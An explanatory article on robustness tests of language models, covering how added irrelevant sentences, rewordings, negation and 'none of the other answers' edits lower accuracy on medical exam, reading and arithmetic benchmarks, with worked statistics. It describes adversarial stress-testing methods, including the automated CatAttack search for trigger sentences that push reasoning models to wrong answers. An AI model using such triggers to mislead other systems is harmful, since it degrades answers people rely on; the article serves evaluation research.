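# How irrelevant details and inverted questions affect the answers of large language models

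## How a robustness test of question answering works

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. Researchers test the models' knowledge largely with exam questions, often from medical licensing exams, which are hard, have an agreed answer key and resemble the papers that human doctors sit. The models score highly on these exams. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) reports strong results on multiple-choice questions of this kind but weaker results on complex medical reasoning. One reason to doubt that the exam score measures medical ability is that it can fall when someone edits the questions in ways that would not trouble a doctor.

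A robustness test measures how much a model's score falls when its questions are changed. The tester records which of the original, or "clean", questions the model gets right, changes every question in one controlled way, and asks again. If the same answer is still correct after the edit, the edit is called an answer-preserving change, and the medical content of the questions can't explain a fall in the score.

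### How a model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the whole of the text so far, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. A multiple-choice question goes in as one stretch of text: the patient's story, the question, and the options with their letters. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) describes a simple way to read off the answer. The tester looks only at the scores of the tokens A, B, C and D and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, which for option A is

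P(A) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + e^(s_C) + e^(s_D)),

where s_A is the score of A, and so on. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

Suppose the four scores are 3, 0, 2 and 0. Option A then gets a probability of 68% and option C 25%. If adding a sentence to the question raises C's score to 2.9, A still wins, with 50% against 45%, and accuracy does not change. If C's score rises to 3.2, C wins. A right-or-wrong score therefore detects a disturbance only if it changes which option scores highest.

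Reading the model's choice from its first token can produce the wrong answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first word would be mistaken for option A. The alternative is to let the model write a full reply and extract the choice afterwards. In *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a second model extracts the choice, with instructions not to solve the question itself, and flags replies that contain no clear choice or several conflicting ones. These flags matter in a robustness test because an edit that only makes the choice harder to extract can lower the score without causing any new medical error.

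Testers also need full replies when the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A tester can prompt for this by telling the model to work step by step. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are trained to write a long chain of thought by default. The reasoning becomes part of the input for the final answer, so an irrelevant detail that enters the reasoning can influence the conclusion.

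Developers commonly use two other techniques to improve accuracy in medicine. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower body of material, such as medical questions. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and adds passages from an outside source, such as a textbook, to the prompt. These techniques may not protect against irrelevant text, and retrieval can introduce more of it.

### MedQA

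Most of the medical tests start from one public collection, MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, using questions from real and mock licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The US part holds 12,723 questions: 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. Robustness studies mostly use the test questions. Each US question has four options because Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random. The best system they tried in 2020 answered 36.7% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a small MedQA sample, and they answered between 81% and 96% correctly.

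A typical question opens with a vignette, a short patient story. Jin and colleagues give an example about a 27-year-old man with pain on urination. He has recently had unprotected sex, his urine contains white blood cells, and the urine culture grows nothing. The answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. The vignette also mentions his diabetes, his insulin pump and his mother's rheumatoid arthritis, and one of the wrong options is lupus, an autoimmune disease like the mother's. Even a clean question can therefore contain unhelpful detail, and a model that does well on MedQA already handles some of it, at least the kind that exam writers include.

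### Four changes to one question

An invented vignette, much easier than the real ones, shows what testers do.

> A 30-year-old man has had sneezing, a runny nose and itchy eyes every April for five years. The symptoms are gone by June. He has no fever. Which of the following is the most likely cause?
>
> A. Tree pollen
> B. House dust mites
> C. Influenza virus
> D. A bacterial sinus infection

The answer is A. Dust mites cause trouble all year round, and neither infection would return every April and leave on time.

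| Change | What the model now reads | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant sentence | The vignette gains "His sister had influenza last winter." | Stays: tree pollen |
| Rewording | "For five years, from April to the end of May, a man of 30 has had rhinorrhoea, sneezing and ocular itching. He is afebrile." | Stays: tree pollen |
| Negation | "Which of the following is *not* the likely cause?", with only tree pollen and influenza virus as options | Changes: influenza virus |
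| NOTA | Option A reads "None of the other answers" | The letter stays A, but the words behind it change |

The added sentence is a distractor, meaning text with no bearing on the correct answer. (Exam writers use that word for an incorrect answer choice, which is called a wrong option here.) A sister's illness months ago doesn't explain five Aprils of sneezing, but the sentence is designed to repeat a word from option C. MedDistractQA, a test set from Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, also takes the terms for its added sentences from the wrong options. A sentence about the sister's cello lessons would be a milder test because it wouldn't repeat a term from a wrong option.

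Rewording is meant to change a question's language without adding or removing information. "Rhinorrhoea" means a runny nose and "afebrile" means without fever, so a doctor reads the two versions as the same case.

Negating a question, also called polarity inversion, requires changing the options as well as the wording. Adding "not" to the original four-option question would make three options correct, since mites, influenza and sinusitis are all unlikely causes. The simplest fix is to cut the options to two, so that the correct answer switches from one to the other. The negated version can also catch a program that ignores every edit and repeats its old answer. That program would keep its full score on the irrelevant sentence and the rewording, but get the negated question wrong.

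NOTA stands for "none of the other answers". The patient still has a pollen allergy, but the familiar phrase is no longer on the list, and the model has to rule out all three remaining options. This change works only if all three are wrong. Most exam questions ask for the *most likely* cause, so the second-best option may be defensible once the best is removed. If option B had been "grass pollen", which overlaps with tree pollen in many places, a doctor could reasonably have picked it.

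### Measuring the change

Robustness tests usually report the fall in accuracy, either in percentage points or relative to the starting accuracy, and readers easily confuse the two. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) added ten irrelevant sentences to each of 512 MedQA cases with the answer options removed. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, named the right diagnosis in 38.87% of the clean cases and 29.49% of the altered ones. That is a fall of 9.4 percentage points, or 24% of the starting accuracy. Cai and colleagues write "9.4%", which a reader could take either way, and Bedi and colleagues use the word "relative" for falls that are differences in percentage points.

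Percentage points are the better default for reporting a drop in accuracy, because they give the number of extra errors per hundred questions. Relative drops make weak models look worse, because a loss of 9 points is a tenth of the score for a model at 90% and almost a quarter for one at 39%.

Neither figure shows what happened to individual questions. Take 1,000 questions, of which a model gets 900 right before an edit and 840 after it. Accuracy has fallen from 90% to 84%, by 6 points, or 6.7% in relative terms. Behind the net loss of 60 there may be traffic in both directions:

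| | Right after | Wrong after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Right before** | 810 | 90 lost |
| **Wrong before** | 30 gained | 70 |

After the edit, 90 correct answers became wrong and 30 wrong answers became correct. In all, 120 results changed, twice the net loss of 60 correct answers.

Could this be chance? McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the 120 questions whose result changed. The other 880 came out the same both times and so cannot tell the two versions apart. If the edit had no effect on accuracy, a changed question would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. In 120 tosses one expects about 60 of each, and the difference between heads and tails typically comes to about √120, or 11. Here the difference is 60, some five and a half times as large. McNemar's statistic is the square of that ratio:

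(90 − 30)² / (90 + 30) = 3,600 / 120 = 30.

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. For this statistic, that means a value above 3.84. Chance alone would produce a value of 30 or more about four times in a hundred million. A common variant of the test subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That gives 29, which is also well above the threshold.

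The numbers of losses and gains matter as much as the difference between them. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) applies the test to two models with 99.7% and 99.6% accuracy on 10,000 examples. If the first model is right on 11 examples that the second gets wrong, and wrong on 1 that the second gets right, the statistic is 8.3, and the probability of a value at least that large by chance is 0.0039. If the counts are 25 and 15, the gap in accuracy is the same, but the statistic drops to 2.5 and the probability rises to 0.11, which is very weak evidence that the models differ.

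Small test sets make real effects hard to detect. When few answers change, testers replace the approximation above with an exact calculation. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this when fewer than 25 answers change. On a set of 68 questions, a model that gains no correct answers has to lose six, almost 9 percentage points, before the exact probability falls below 5%. A real drop of 4 points would usually go undetected on a set of that size.

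A large statistic doesn't show why accuracy fell. A value of 30 is as consistent with a model misled by irrelevant text as with edits that accidentally changed the right answers.

### What a fair test needs

Someone with medical training therefore has to check that the answer key is still correct after the edit. In the NOTA study by Bedi and colleagues, a clinician's check left 68 usable questions out of 100. Cai and colleagues had one clinician review the added sentences in 51 of their 512 cases, and the clinician found none that could affect the diagnosis. But finding no problems in 51 cases is still compatible with problems in nearly 6% of the full set, which could be enough to account for the drops of only 1.5 and 2.1 points in the two strongest models' scores.

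One of their own examples shows how hard it is to judge whether a detail is irrelevant. A man has kidney failure and mottled feet two weeks after a heart procedure, which points to cholesterol fragments blocking small vessels. An added sentence mentions his new granite countertops. Llama 3.1 8B answered that granite contains silica and that silica exposure had caused scleroderma, a disease of connective tissue. The diagnosis is wrong, and owning a countertop is not an exposure worth considering. But silica dust is a recognised risk factor for scleroderma in people who work with stone, so the sentence was more relevant than the one about his fondness for documentaries.

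Rewording needs the same scrutiny. The reworded version of this case changes a bare creatinine value of 4.2 to "quite high at 4.2". The value is the same, but the new wording supplies a little of the interpretation that the model would otherwise have to do itself.

Added sentences might also lower the score simply by making the question longer. Cai and colleagues checked this by replacing every character of the ten sentences with blank space. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 38.97%, almost the same as on the unmodified questions, against 29.49% with the real sentences. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the content lowered the score. Many models encode a run of spaces as only a few tokens, so the blank version may have been much shorter in tokens than the real sentences. Meaningless words of the same token length would be a stricter control.

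Test scores also vary by chance. Most models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The same question can therefore get different answers on different days. If a test uses only the questions a model got right the first time, some of those answers were lucky, and the score will fall on a second attempt even if the questions haven't changed.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable token. If an edit to a true-or-false question lowers the probability of the correct answer from 51% to 49%, a model at zero temperature goes from always right to always wrong, which exaggerates the effect of the edit. Miller recommends using the probabilities themselves when the model answers immediately, and otherwise asking each question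 several times and averaging. In his worked example, a second answer per question removes a third of the variance of the overall score and four answers remove half. Repeats can never remove more than two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

Miller warns against counting repeated answers to one question as independent evidence. Cai and colleagues ran every case three times, and their published probabilities are consistent with a calculation that treats the 1,536 answers as separate cases, which overstates the certainty of the results. Their test also ignores the pairing of clean and altered versions, which tends to understate it, so correcting both problems could strengthen or weaken their borderline results.

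Repeating each question can also reveal damage that does not show in the average. If 60 correct answers become wrong and 60 wrong answers become correct, accuracy stays the same and McNemar's statistic is zero. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for this pattern by placing long passages of random made-up words in front of benchmark questions. They collected 20 answers per question without the passages and 20 with them. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, the average accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 changed by 0.0 points, but it fell by 19.7 points in the worst-affected tenth of the questions.

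Picking out the worst tenth would show a fall even if the passages had no effect, since some questions always get worse answers the second time. Zhang and colleagues estimated this spurious fall by drawing both the "before" and "after" answers from the clean runs, then subtracted it, which left a fall of 19.7 points.

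## Irrelevant sentences in reading and arithmetic problems

The added-sentence test comes from outside medicine. Researchers used it on reading passages in 2017 and on school arithmetic in 2023. Arithmetic suits the test because each problem has one numerical answer, so anyone can check that an added sentence doesn't change it. The measured drop in scores ranges from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points, and much of that variation depends on the content of the sentence. A sentence that could pass for part of the solution does far more harm than one about an unrelated subject.

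### Sentences that imitate the question

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. The systems of the time were neural networks, much smaller than today's language models, that picked out a phrase as the answer. The best scored within a few points of humans, but Jia and Liang suspected that they were often just matching words.

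"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" (Jia and Liang, 2017) tests models with a sentence that looks like an answer to the question but isn't one. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program first changes ABC to NBC and "domestic" to "foreign". It then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, "Central Park", and forms the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and other crowdworkers remove any sentence that contradicts the right answer. The surviving sentence is added to the end of the paragraph.

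Jia and Liang tested the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence on sixteen published systems, using 1,000 questions. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap and gives partial credit. If the right answer is "John Elway", for example, the reply "Elway" scores 67 out of 100. The average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when the program tried up to five sentences per question on each system and kept the one that lowered the score most. With one sentence picked at random, the average was 46.6, so about 10 of the 39 lost points come from choosing the worst case.

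Human scores also fell further when Jia and Liang counted the worst of several attempts (from 92.6 to 79.5) than when they added one random sentence (from 92.6 to 89.2), because answering several versions of a question gives a person more chances to make a mistake.

In the four systems that Jia and Liang examined closely, 96.6% of the new errors were phrases from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for humans. The systems did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves little in common between the question and the added sentence. Jia and Liang call the weakness "overstability", meaning that a system treats two sentences as equivalent although a changed word has given them different meanings. A system with the opposite weakness changes its answer when a rewording leaves the meaning the same.

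Training on such sentences raised one system's score on altered passages from 34.8 to 70.4. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to skip the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reported better scores from versions of BERT, an early transformer model from Google, but attributed them largely to higher scores on clean passages rather than to any extra robustness.

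### Topic, names and numbers

The arithmetic tests start from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) picked 100 of these problems and added one irrelevant sentence to each, just before the question. They called the result GSM-IC, for "irrelevant context".

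In one problem, Jeanne wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. She has 5 tickets, so she needs 8 more. The added sentence comes from a template with blanks for a person and a number, which let Shi and colleagues vary three things separately:

- The topic can be close to the problem (someone rides some number of kilometres to the bus station) or far from it (someone's shoe size).
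- The person can be connected to a character in the problem, such as Jeanne's neighbour, or a stranger called Ada.
- The number can be of similar size to those in the problem, which they defined as within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or well outside that range.

The combinations produced 58,052 altered problems, and Shi and colleagues tested a sample of 4,000 on two models that OpenAI has since withdrawn. With chain-of-thought prompting, the accuracy of code-davinci-002 fell from 95.0% on the clean problems to 72.4% on the altered ones, and that of text-davinci-003 fell from 80.0% to 68.4%.

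| Added sentence | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Related topic | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| Unrelated topic | 80.7% | 72.9% |
| Person connected to a character | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| Stranger | 76.6% | 68.1% |
| Number of similar size | 70.2% | 67.2% |
| Number of very different size | 74.6% | 69.6% |

The topic of the irrelevant sentence mattered most for both models. Shared names affected only one of them, and the size of the number made a difference of at most 4 points.

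A model can make a mistake even when it doesn't use the irrelevant number. In another problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she spends on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48. The added sentence is about a neighbour who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. When code-davinci-002 first broke the problem into smaller questions, it applied the neighbour's 10 months to Maria and answered $960. With an ordinary chain of thought, it answered $96, the price of twelve bars. That calculation doesn't use the 10, but the model had copied the neighbour's shopping into its reasoning and did not account for how long the soap lasts.

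The clean score of 95% overstates code-davinci-002's ability, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. With the same prompt, the model scored 60.3% on the 1,000 problems from which they drew these 100. Some of its successes on the 100 were probably lucky, so part of the 22.6-point fall may not be due to distraction. The comparison between sentences on related and unrelated topics is more reliable, because both kinds were added to practically the same problems.

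Shi and colleagues also found that code-davinci-002 solved six of the 100 problems regardless of which sentence they added. This count understates how often the model was right, because the sample holds about 40 versions of each problem and the model had to solve them all. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 for only about 13% of the problems.

### A number that seems to belong in the sum

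GSM-IC varied the size of the irrelevant number, but the number always described something separate from the quantities in the problem, like a neighbour's journey. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) added irrelevant details about the things that the problem asks the model to count.

The researchers first turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. This reduces the advantage of models that saw the published questions during training. Most models were slightly less accurate on the new versions, though critics dispute whether the differences exceed chance. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. The accuracy of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%.

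For the second test, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that looks relevant but changes nothing. ("No-op" is a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.) Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. How many does he have? The calculation is

44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190.

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both worked out the 88 kiwis for Sunday correctly, but then subtracted the five small ones, which should have been counted, and answered 185 instead of 190. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained many similar problems in which a remark like the one about size did call for a subtraction.

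The table compares adding an irrelevant clause with a control in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added two clauses that the model needs to solve the problem, such as another price band and a discount on a phone bill.

| Model | Templated problems | Two necessary clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
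| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

All six models did worse with the irrelevant clause than with two clauses that made the problem longer and harder, so extra length can't explain the result. GPT-4o lost 32 points, more than the much weaker code-davinci-002 lost on GSM-IC. The two tests differ in other ways too, but an irrelevant number seems to do much more harm when it fits into the calculation than when it only appears in the problem.

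Mirzadeh and colleagues report a largest drop of "over 65%", which is the difference in percentage points between Phi-3-mini's 83.7% on the full GSM8K test and its 18.0% on GSM-NoOp. The templated problems are the proper comparison, and measured from them the drop is 62.7 points, or 78% of the starting accuracy. The models all date from 2024 or earlier. The strongest, the early reasoning model o1-preview, lost 15 points, so the 65% figure is a poor guide to how much a current system would lose.

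Worked examples did not help much. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same problem into the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause, so the model only had to repeat the steps with new numbers. Accuracy stayed within its normal variation for most models, though a few weaker ones improved considerably. Shi and colleagues had found modest gains from using an example that contained an irrelevant sentence and from telling the model that it could ignore such information.

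Some of the GSM-NoOp problems are less fair than the one about kiwis. In one, Liam buys stationery at stated prices, and the question is what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is $291, because last year's prices are irrelevant, but o1-preview applied them and answered $261.90. In another, someone buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3, and the question asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models removed the donated items and answered $39. Question writers normally expect the solver to use a condition that follows "if" or "assuming", so some people would make the same mistake. Unlike Jia and Liang, Mirzadeh and colleagues give no human scores for comparison.

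### Setting the number of distractors exactly

GSM-DC, a test introduced in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), measures how much worse models do as more irrelevant facts are added to a problem, which a test with only one added clause cannot measure. Each problem is generated from a dependency graph, a diagram in which every point is a quantity and every arrow means that one quantity is needed to work out another. The arrows never form a loop, so a program can order the quantities so that each depends only on earlier ones. The steps that lead to the requested quantity form the solution path.

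In the GSM-DC example, the task is to find the number of meat markets on the Arts Campus. The Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, so 4. The Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as there are Zion Markets, so 16. GSM-DC does all arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so the answer is 1. This keeps the numbers small so that mistakes in long multiplication don't affect the results.

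The program then adds quantities that aren't needed for the solution. One is the number of T&T supermarkets on the Engineering Campus, which is unconnected to the other quantities. Another is the number of seafood supermarkets on the Arts Campus, defined as the sum of the three quantities above. A model could calculate this sum but doesn't need it to answer the question. The added quantities may depend on those in the solution, but never the reverse, so the correct answer cannot change and no human has to check it. Finally, the program writes each relation as a sentence and shuffles the relevant and irrelevant sentences together.

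Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five reasoning steps and one to fifteen distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. The prompt included five worked examples and a background section that stated the relevant dependencies. On five-step problems, xAI's Grok 3 Beta scored 43% with one distractor and 19% with fifteen, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Every problem contained at least one distractor, so there is no distractor-free score for comparison.

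These low figures are for step accuracy, which gives credit only if every equation in the solution is correct and uses only quantities that the model has already defined. The accuracy of the final answers also fell as distractors increased, but it fell less and stayed much higher.

Yang and colleagues also report that each extra distractor does more damage in deeper problems. They describe the error rate E with a power law,

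E ∝ m^δ,

where m is the number of distractors and the exponent δ measures how sensitive the model is to them. For Grok 3 Beta they estimate δ at about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems. Doubling the number of distractors would then raise the error rate by 8% in the first case and 40% in the second, in relative terms.

The second exponent does not fit the step accuracies. It implies that increasing the distractors from one to fifteen should multiply the error rate by 15^0.49, or nearly four. Grok's step error rate on five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of only 1.4, and quadrupling 57% would give a rate above 100%. The formula may describe a narrower range or a different kind of error. The finding that accuracy falls as distractors accumulate doesn't depend on the formula, but the exact growth rate is doubtful.

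The distractors in GSM-DC have the same topic, names and number range as the relevant facts, and the model could use any of them in a calculation. The test therefore measures the effect of adding more of the most harmful kind of distractor.

### One sentence for every problem

Other irrelevant sentences are general enough to attach to any problem. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for such sentences with an automated search they named CatAttack. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so the researchers searched on a cheaper model and then tried the results on the reasoning models.

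Rajeev and colleagues began with 2,000 mathematics problems and dropped the 382 that the cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, already got wrong. For each of the remaining 1,618, GPT-4o made up to twenty attempts to add text that would lead DeepSeek V3 to a wrong answer. It succeeded on 574. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 114 of these altered problems wrong. Rajeev and colleagues then checked these successful alterations by hand and found that only 60% preserved the problem's original meaning. In the rest, the supposedly irrelevant text had changed the question.

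From the valid cases, the researchers extracted three sentences that did not refer to any particular problem. One is advice to save at least 20% of earnings, another is a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the third is a question about whether the answer could be around 175. In one example, a coin lands heads on its first two flips, and the problem is to find the probability of at least 10 heads in 12 flips. The correct answer is 7/128, but the model answered 7/32 when the sentence about cats was attached.

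Rajeev and colleagues then attached each sentence to 225 new problems, and counted a problem as wrong if any of the three sentences produced a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose from 1.5% on the clean problems to 4.5%. The rate for a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%. The abstract describes the increase as "greater than 300%", but a rise from 1.5% to 4.5% is an increase of 200%.

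A problem counts as failed if the model answers it wrongly with any of three irrelevant sentences, so the model has three chances to fail. If the sentences had no effect and errors were random, three attempts with a 1.5% error rate would still produce a combined rate of 4.4%, almost exactly what Rajeev and colleagues found. Real errors cluster on hard problems, which would lower that figure, and Rajeev and colleagues do not make clear whether their 1.5% baseline already allows for repeated attempts. The results for single sentences are easier to interpret.

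| Added sentence | DeepSeek-R1, errors relative to clean | Smaller model, errors relative to clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice to save 20% of earnings | 1.7 times | 1.94 times |
| Cats sleep most of their lives | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |

The sentence about cats, which gave the study its name, had no measurable effect on DeepSeek-R1 on its own. The abstract's statement that this sentence more than doubles the chance of an error doesn't match these figures for either model. The two sentences that did affect DeepSeek-R1 both contain a number, but doubling the error rate from 1.5% to 3% means only three or four more wrong answers among 225 problems.

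The question about 175 isn't irrelevant either, because it suggests an answer. A model that gives weight to its user's suggestions will treat it differently from a remark about cats. The values in the published example for this sentence also appear to be reversed. The example lists the model's answer as changing from 171.43 to 160, but 160 is correct, so if the order is right, the sentence helped.

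The additions also made some replies longer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote at least twice as much as before on 16.2% of the altered problems, and OpenAI's o1 did so on 9.9%. However, a reasoning model's reply length varies between runs of the same prompt, and these percentages aren't adjusted for that variation.

### Whether mere presence does harm

The cat result suggests that a strong model can disregard one short, unrelated sentence, but a larger amount of unrelated text may still lower its accuracy. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model, scored 87.7% on problems from the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, but 81.3% when each problem came with a random document.

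More sensitive measurements do find an effect of short sentences. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the score that a model gives to the correct next token instead of checking whether the answer is right. They used five open models that had not been trained as assistants. In their running example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the score of "Berlin" by 1.1. If the other scores stayed the same, this would cut the odds of "Berlin" to about a third. The single word "Calculator" lowers the score by only 0.2.

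A test that only marks answers right or wrong would not detect such a drop on easy questions, where the correct token is far more likely than any other. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports a small drop of the same kind after irrelevant or random text in every model tested except Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the only one whose name indicates that it was trained to follow instructions.

Both studies also found that a sentence on a related topic can raise the correct token's score. When the prompt was only "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama 3.1 8B's top continuations included "love" and "football". When a sentence stating that the primary language in Russia is Russian came first, they included "Spanish". The added sentence contains a wrong answer, "Russian", but it also makes clear that the question is about an actual language. The arithmetic problems were already clear, so a related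 sentence could not help in this way and could only add extra material to the calculation.

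## Irrelevant details added to medical exam questions

Cai and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Quiroz and colleagues, who found that fewer than 20% of the words in a medical conversation were medically significant. Exam vignettes leave out most of the irrelevant talk. This difference matters more now that hospitals are adopting ambient dictation, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, because small talk can end up in text that a language model later reads.

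When researchers add sentences to medical exam questions, the drop in a model's score depends on the kind of sentence. Adding several everyday details about a patient's life lowers a strong model's score by about 2 points. Adding one sentence that uses a term from a wrong option lowers the scores of some open models by 18 to 20 points. False medical claims change about half of the answers that models first got right, but tests with such claims don't measure the effect of irrelevant details, because the claims are relevant to the question.

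### Medical terms in non-medical sentences

Vishwanath and colleagues built MedDistractQA by adding a sentence to the vignette in each MedQA question. They took a medical term from one of the wrong options and had GPT-4o write a short sentence that contains the term but has no clinical value. In the figurative version, the term has another meaning or is part of a figure of speech, as in a remark that the patient's zodiac sign is Cancer. In the bystander version, a person or animal other than the patient has the condition, such as an aunt's fish that had a heart attack.

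In one example where the irrelevant detail is figurative, a six-year-old boy has had painful, frequent urination for two days, and his urine is red and cloudy. The question asks for the features of the virus responsible. Adenovirus, a well-known cause of bloody bladder infections in children, has double-stranded DNA and no envelope, which is option D. In the added sentence, the boy jokes that his favourite mystery novel has a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. Option A is a virus with single-stranded DNA and no envelope.

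GPT-4o chose A because of the joke, although its written reasoning included a sound medical objection to that answer. It described the joke as a "hint" and a "direct clue" to option A, "even though Parvovirus is not typically associated with UTIs" (urinary tract infections).

In one bystander example, a drowsy 46-year-old man smells of alcohol, slurs his speech and walks unsteadily. His blood alcohol is only 0.04%, too low to explain his condition, so the best answer is benzodiazepine intoxication. The added detail is that his aunt's friend carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o correctly used the alcohol level to rule out drunkenness, but counted the candy as evidence that the man had low blood sugar. The quoted reasoning never mentions that the candy belongs to someone else. The model that applied a neighbour's shopping habits to Maria in the arithmetic problem made a similar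 mistake.

### How much accuracy the models lost

Vishwanath and colleagues tested 29 models. Accuracy fell by 2.2 to 17.8 percentage points in the figurative version and by 1.3 to 17.9 points in the bystander version. Open models, which anyone can download, lost almost three times as much accuracy on average as proprietary ones.

| Group | Models | Average loss, figurative | Average loss, bystander |
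| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open, general | 18 | 10.9 points | 10.6 points |
| Open, medical | 3 | 10.0 points | 9.0 points |
| Proprietary | 8 | 3.8 points | 3.7 points |

The proprietary models were also more accurate on the clean questions, which may explain their advantage. Across all the models, clean accuracy correlated with resistance to the added sentence at 0.76 for the figurative version and 0.70 for the bystander version, so it accounts for 58% and 49% of the variation in the losses. The scoring doesn't explain this correlation, because a model that starts with more correct answers can lose more of them. The most resistant models included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3.

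The smallest losses, of 1 or 2 points, don't fit the conclusion by Vishwanath and colleagues that language models lack the logical mechanisms to separate relevant from irrelevant clinical information. A model without that ability would lose far more when a sentence points to a wrong option.

Medical fine-tuning made no significant difference across the groups, but with only three medical models the comparison could easily miss a real effect. Two of them, Meerkat and UltraMedical, allow a better comparison because both were built on Llama 3 8B. Both beat that base model on clean questions. Meerkat also lost significantly less accuracy than the base model in both versions of the test. UltraMedical seemed to lose more, but that difference could be due to chance. Some medical training may therefore help, and the abstract's statement that fine-tuning did not change the effect is too broad.

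Distillation trains a small model on reasoning written by a larger one. Distilled models scored lower on the clean questions and lost significantly more accuracy in the bystander version.

Accuracy fell by an average of 10.1 points on diagnosis questions, more than on most other types. It rose by 2.2 points on legal and ethical questions. The options in those questions are usually actions rather than diseases, so an irrelevant medical term may be less likely to mislead a model.

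The same research group repeated the figurative test on neurosurgery questions in *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025). The questions came from the Congress of Neurological Surgeons, and trainee neurosurgeons use them to prepare for their board exams. The group left out 1,061 questions with images or other attachments and tested 28 models on the remaining 2,904. Scores fell by 5.6 to 20.4 points for general open models and by 1.4 to 6.7 points for proprietary models. Six models passed the exam without the added sentences, and one of those six failed with them.

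Models that scored higher on the clean exam again lost less accuracy when irrelevant details were added. General open models lost the most accuracy on neuropathology, the study of diseased nervous tissue. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest this may be because many of its technical terms have more than one meaning.

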